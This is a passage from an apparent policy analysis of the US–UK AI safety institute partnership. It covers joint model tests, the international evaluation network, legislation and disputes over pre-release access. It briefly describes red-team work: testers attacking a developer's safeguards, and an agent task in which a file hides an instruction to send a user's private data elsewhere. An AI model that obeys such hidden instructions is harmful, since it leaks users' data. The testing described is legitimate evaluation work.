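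The case for legal powers is that voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a test matters most. A developer in a hurry can shorten the test, and one with something to hide can refuse it. A statute could set a minimum testing time, require developers to provide the version that customers will get, and let the testers publish their findings. It would also hold all companies to the same rules, so that those that cooperate don't lose time to competitors that refuse.

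The September dispute is weaker evidence for a British law than it first appears. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Under a wider rule, the British government would have been demanding the model while the American government asked Anthropic to wait. Britain needed a commitment from the American government in September, and the memorandum does not contain one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI testing industry and research into neglected security problems.

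The plans for AI legislation that the British government announced in October would not give the institute a right to see companies' models. Narayan's proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, also lists new arrangements for responding to incidents. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. It would outlaw building superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to track and limit any systems that might lead to it, which would presumably take some power to inspect them. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support.

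In the United States, the Center for AI Policy argued after the first joint test that Congress should authorise the US institute. That would protect it from abolition by executive order but would not by itself require companies to submit to tests. President Trump has argued that developers should largely regulate themselves, and his administration recently had companies sign a self-regulation accord, according to Butcher. On 9 October, in a sign of a stricter approach, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement is much weaker than a duty to submit models for testing before release.

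## Did the partnership change how governments test AI, and did it fade?

Besides joint tests, the two governments promised in the memorandum to take a shared approach to evaluation, consider staff exchanges and work with other governments. Outsiders can check for signs of each, but it is harder to show that the memorandum caused them, because the governments had already said in November 2023 that their institutes would work together.

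### Tools, tasks and staff

The UK institute's best-known contribution to other testers is Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It handles routine testing tasks, such as sending prompts to a model, giving it tools to use and grading its answers. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related British tools. The memorandum did not lead to the creation of Inspect. The institute released the code on 21 April 2024, only 20 days after the signing, so the work must have started earlier. Other governments could also adopt the software without any agreement.

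The memorandum is more likely to have changed how the two institutes test together. They worked largely in parallel in 2024 but published a single set of findings on Kimi K3. The UK institute supplied the simulated network, and the US institute probably supplied the method for combining scores, since it produced the charts. The method is inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It estimates a model's ability from which tasks the model solves and how hard they are, so testers can compare models that took different tests. On the institutes' scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

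This is the interoperability that the governments promised in 2024, although a single report is not much evidence that it has become routine. The institutes might have reached the same point without the memorandum. Still, sharing tests and scoring methods takes some trust and regular contact, and the memorandum gave both staffs official permission for that contact.

There is no public sign of a staff exchange. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said in April 2024 that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers," but the institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no announcement of one. In September 2025 the two governments again promised to exchange staff, which suggests they had done little about it by then. A few secondments may still have happened, since neither institute would necessarily publicise them.

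### The Llama 3.1 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Their technical staff met weekly. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

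The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans measured 96.4% accuracy and the British 94.8%, but Singapore measured 89.9%. The institutes then shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these problems, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

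The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension. It includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, to check whether the model makes something up. The scores combine how much of the correct answer the model gives with how much of its answer is correct.

| Institute | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
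| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

The US score was more than nine points higher than the British one, and this time there was no bug to fix. The Americans had spent more time on their prompts and had asked the model to reason. Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans had written all their worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap.

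As in the reports on Claude and o1, changing the test set-up shifted a score by more than most of the differences between models. The institutes discussed agreeing on methods and registering experiments before testing, so they would not have to reconcile results afterwards.

The pilot technically fulfilled the memorandum's promise to test a publicly accessible model, since the published terms do not require a test for dangers or rule out a third country taking part. But it tested school maths and reading comprehension, which reveal little about safety. The two institutes' first published joint test of a dangerous ability in a publicly accessible model was of Kimi K3, almost 28 months after the memorandum was signed.

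### The International Network and the American role

The pilot's results were ready for the first meeting of the International Network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US Commerce and State departments hosted it, and the United States became the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier. On the opening day, *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) described uncertainty looming over the gathering.

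The American role did change, though not in a straight line:

| Date | Network activity | American part |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 pilot | One of three testers |
| November 2024 | Launch in San Francisco | Host and first chair |
| February 2025 | Second exercise, on safety in different languages | Not a listed participant |
| July 2025 | Third exercise, on AI agents | Not a listed participant, but at the Vancouver meeting |
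| December 2025 | San Diego meeting and new name | Host; the UK became coordinator |
| February 2026 | Points of agreement on automated tests | Contributor |
| July 2026 | Seoul meeting and first guidance | Listed member; main source was an American draft |

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The paper came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Some of the work on the exercise had presumably begun under Biden, so the change of president may not fully explain why the US was absent.

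The Americans were again not among the participants in the July 2025 exercise, which had nine members (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In one kind of task, an agent had to read a file for its user that contained a hidden instruction to send private data to someone else. The participants tested two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models graded the agents' conduct, and people checked the grades. The UK institute led the second strand, on hacking. As in the pilot, the participants mainly wanted to improve their methods. American representatives did join the other members in Vancouver, where the Network published the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

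Five months later, the US institute hosted the Network in San Diego. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as both institutes had already done from their own names. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The US institute explained its continued membership by citing its new mandate. It said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence," and that it would keep advocating for US interests. Membership also suited the administration's wider diplomacy because the group only recommends methods. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India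 AI Impact Summit* found some American openness to voluntary cooperation but a refusal to accept binding international rules.

The Network completed its first guidance document in time for the Seoul meeting in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledges that the guidance draws most heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's draft guide to automated benchmarks. The guidance also addresses the problem the three institutes had met in the pilot. It tells testers to score every model by the same criteria, but lets them vary the prompts to find each model's best performance, provided they record the changes. The guidance's reliance on NIST's draft is the best evidence of American influence on common methods, though NIST would probably have written the draft anyway, because writing such guides is its normal work.

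The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is only for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and studies of uplift, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. The two institutes have done most of their joint work in these areas. The guidance also lists both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's testing software, as sources of ready-made benchmarks. The pilot also used both, so the network's members have evidently not settled on one.

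### Britain's other partners

In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) linked interest from abroad to the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

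Two agreements soon followed. On 25 May Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on information sharing, joint research, testing methods and possible staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Its terms closely resemble those of the 2024 US–UK memorandum. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, which the UK institute published on 30 June, the two governments promised to share evaluation practices and align research priorities. Germany's National Security Council had decided to create an institute only on 8 June, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

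The American memorandum may have served as a template, but the UK institute had already announced a similar partnership with Inria, the French computer science institute, in February 2024. The newer agreements give Britain more partners to share methods with. Unlike the United States, however, neither Australia nor Germany has authority over the companies that make the leading American models.

### The 2025 technology agreement

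On 18 September 2025, the American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under one clause, the two institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff, as part of "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation." The clause does not mention joint tests or access to unreleased models. The White House said in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

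The agreement is no more binding than the 2024 memorandum. Its text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal.

That condition mattered because the technology deal fell through almost immediately over disputes about farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Talks had restarted by February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. The promise to strengthen the institutes' partnership may therefore never have taken effect.

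The trade dispute does not seem to have stopped the institutes from working together, since they tested Kimi K3 while the deal's status was uncertain. The 2025 text also leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum does not depend on whether the deal survives.

### The case that the partnership faded

Few people seem to have argued outright that the partnership faded. The published criticism is mostly about one of the institutes or about national policy. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the US institute was renamed in June, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international-law blog Opinio Juris in November 2025, comes closer to saying that the partnership faded. It describes a "sharp turn" by Britain away from AI safety and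 towards American priorities. It points to the two countries' refusal to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and says that both institutes now focus only on security risks.

That last claim is too strong for the UK institute, which in 2026 also published work on chatbots' tendency to flatter users and on workplace productivity. If Britain moved towards American priorities, the two institutes might find it easier to work together. A change of purpose is a fair reason to criticise the partnership, but it does not show that the partners stopped cooperating.

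Events are better evidence that the partnership faded. The institutes went 19 months without publishing a joint test, and the US institute did not take part in two consecutive Network exercises. Its June 2025 mandate named no foreign partner, and the deal meant to strengthen the partnership stalled. In September 2026, the White House asked for American testers to go first, although the UK had a working agreement with the US to share information.

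The dispute over access is the most serious item on this list. But the request came from a White House office, according to Stan, and there is no public evidence that the US institute asked for it. Officials elsewhere in the American government could apparently override the partnership regardless of relations between the two institutes. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) described the administration's reversal in October as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety work.

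### The case that it continued

Some observers saw continuity from the start. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the US institute's 2025 renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, on the group's website). Carson wanted Congress to give the institute more resources and authority, so he had a reason to stress its bipartisan support. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* likewise lists American membership of the Network among the AI safety policies that survived under Trump.

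The institutes' later work largely supports Carson. Both tested Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them in 2025, midway through the gap between joint reports. In July 2026 they produced the Kimi K3 assessment within a week of the model's launch. They would have struggled to agree on tasks, scoring and wording so quickly if they had lost touch.

Two pieces of work in 19 months show that cooperation continued, but not that it remained as close as it was in late 2024.

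### Did it narrow to security and China?

Another possibility is that the institutes kept cooperating, but only on national security and especially on Chinese models. The Kimi K3 test and the US institute's own reports on Chinese models both fit this well. Wider relations between the two countries were also moving towards security. In September 2026 their defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The announcement came within days of the news about access, but the partnership involves different agencies from the two institutes.

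The focus on security is less of a change than it sounds, because the 2024 tests were already mostly about security and did not cover bias or misinformation.

Only one test supports the part of the claim about Chinese models. The institutes' safeguard work in 2025 was on American products, and the Network's guidance applies to models from any country. Even the Kimi K3 assessment needed some help from American companies, because the institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards had been switched off.

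A simpler explanation for the choice of Kimi K3 is that the institutes may be publishing together where it is easiest. A joint report on an unreleased American model requires the developer to give both institutes access, and the American government now has views about who gets access first. A Chinese model already on public sale avoids both problems, and both governments want to know how dangerous it is.

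The institutes have not published a joint report on an unreleased American model since their report on o1 in December 2024. The UK institute reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in December 2026 without the Americans. A new joint report of this kind would be good evidence against the idea that the partnership has narrowed.
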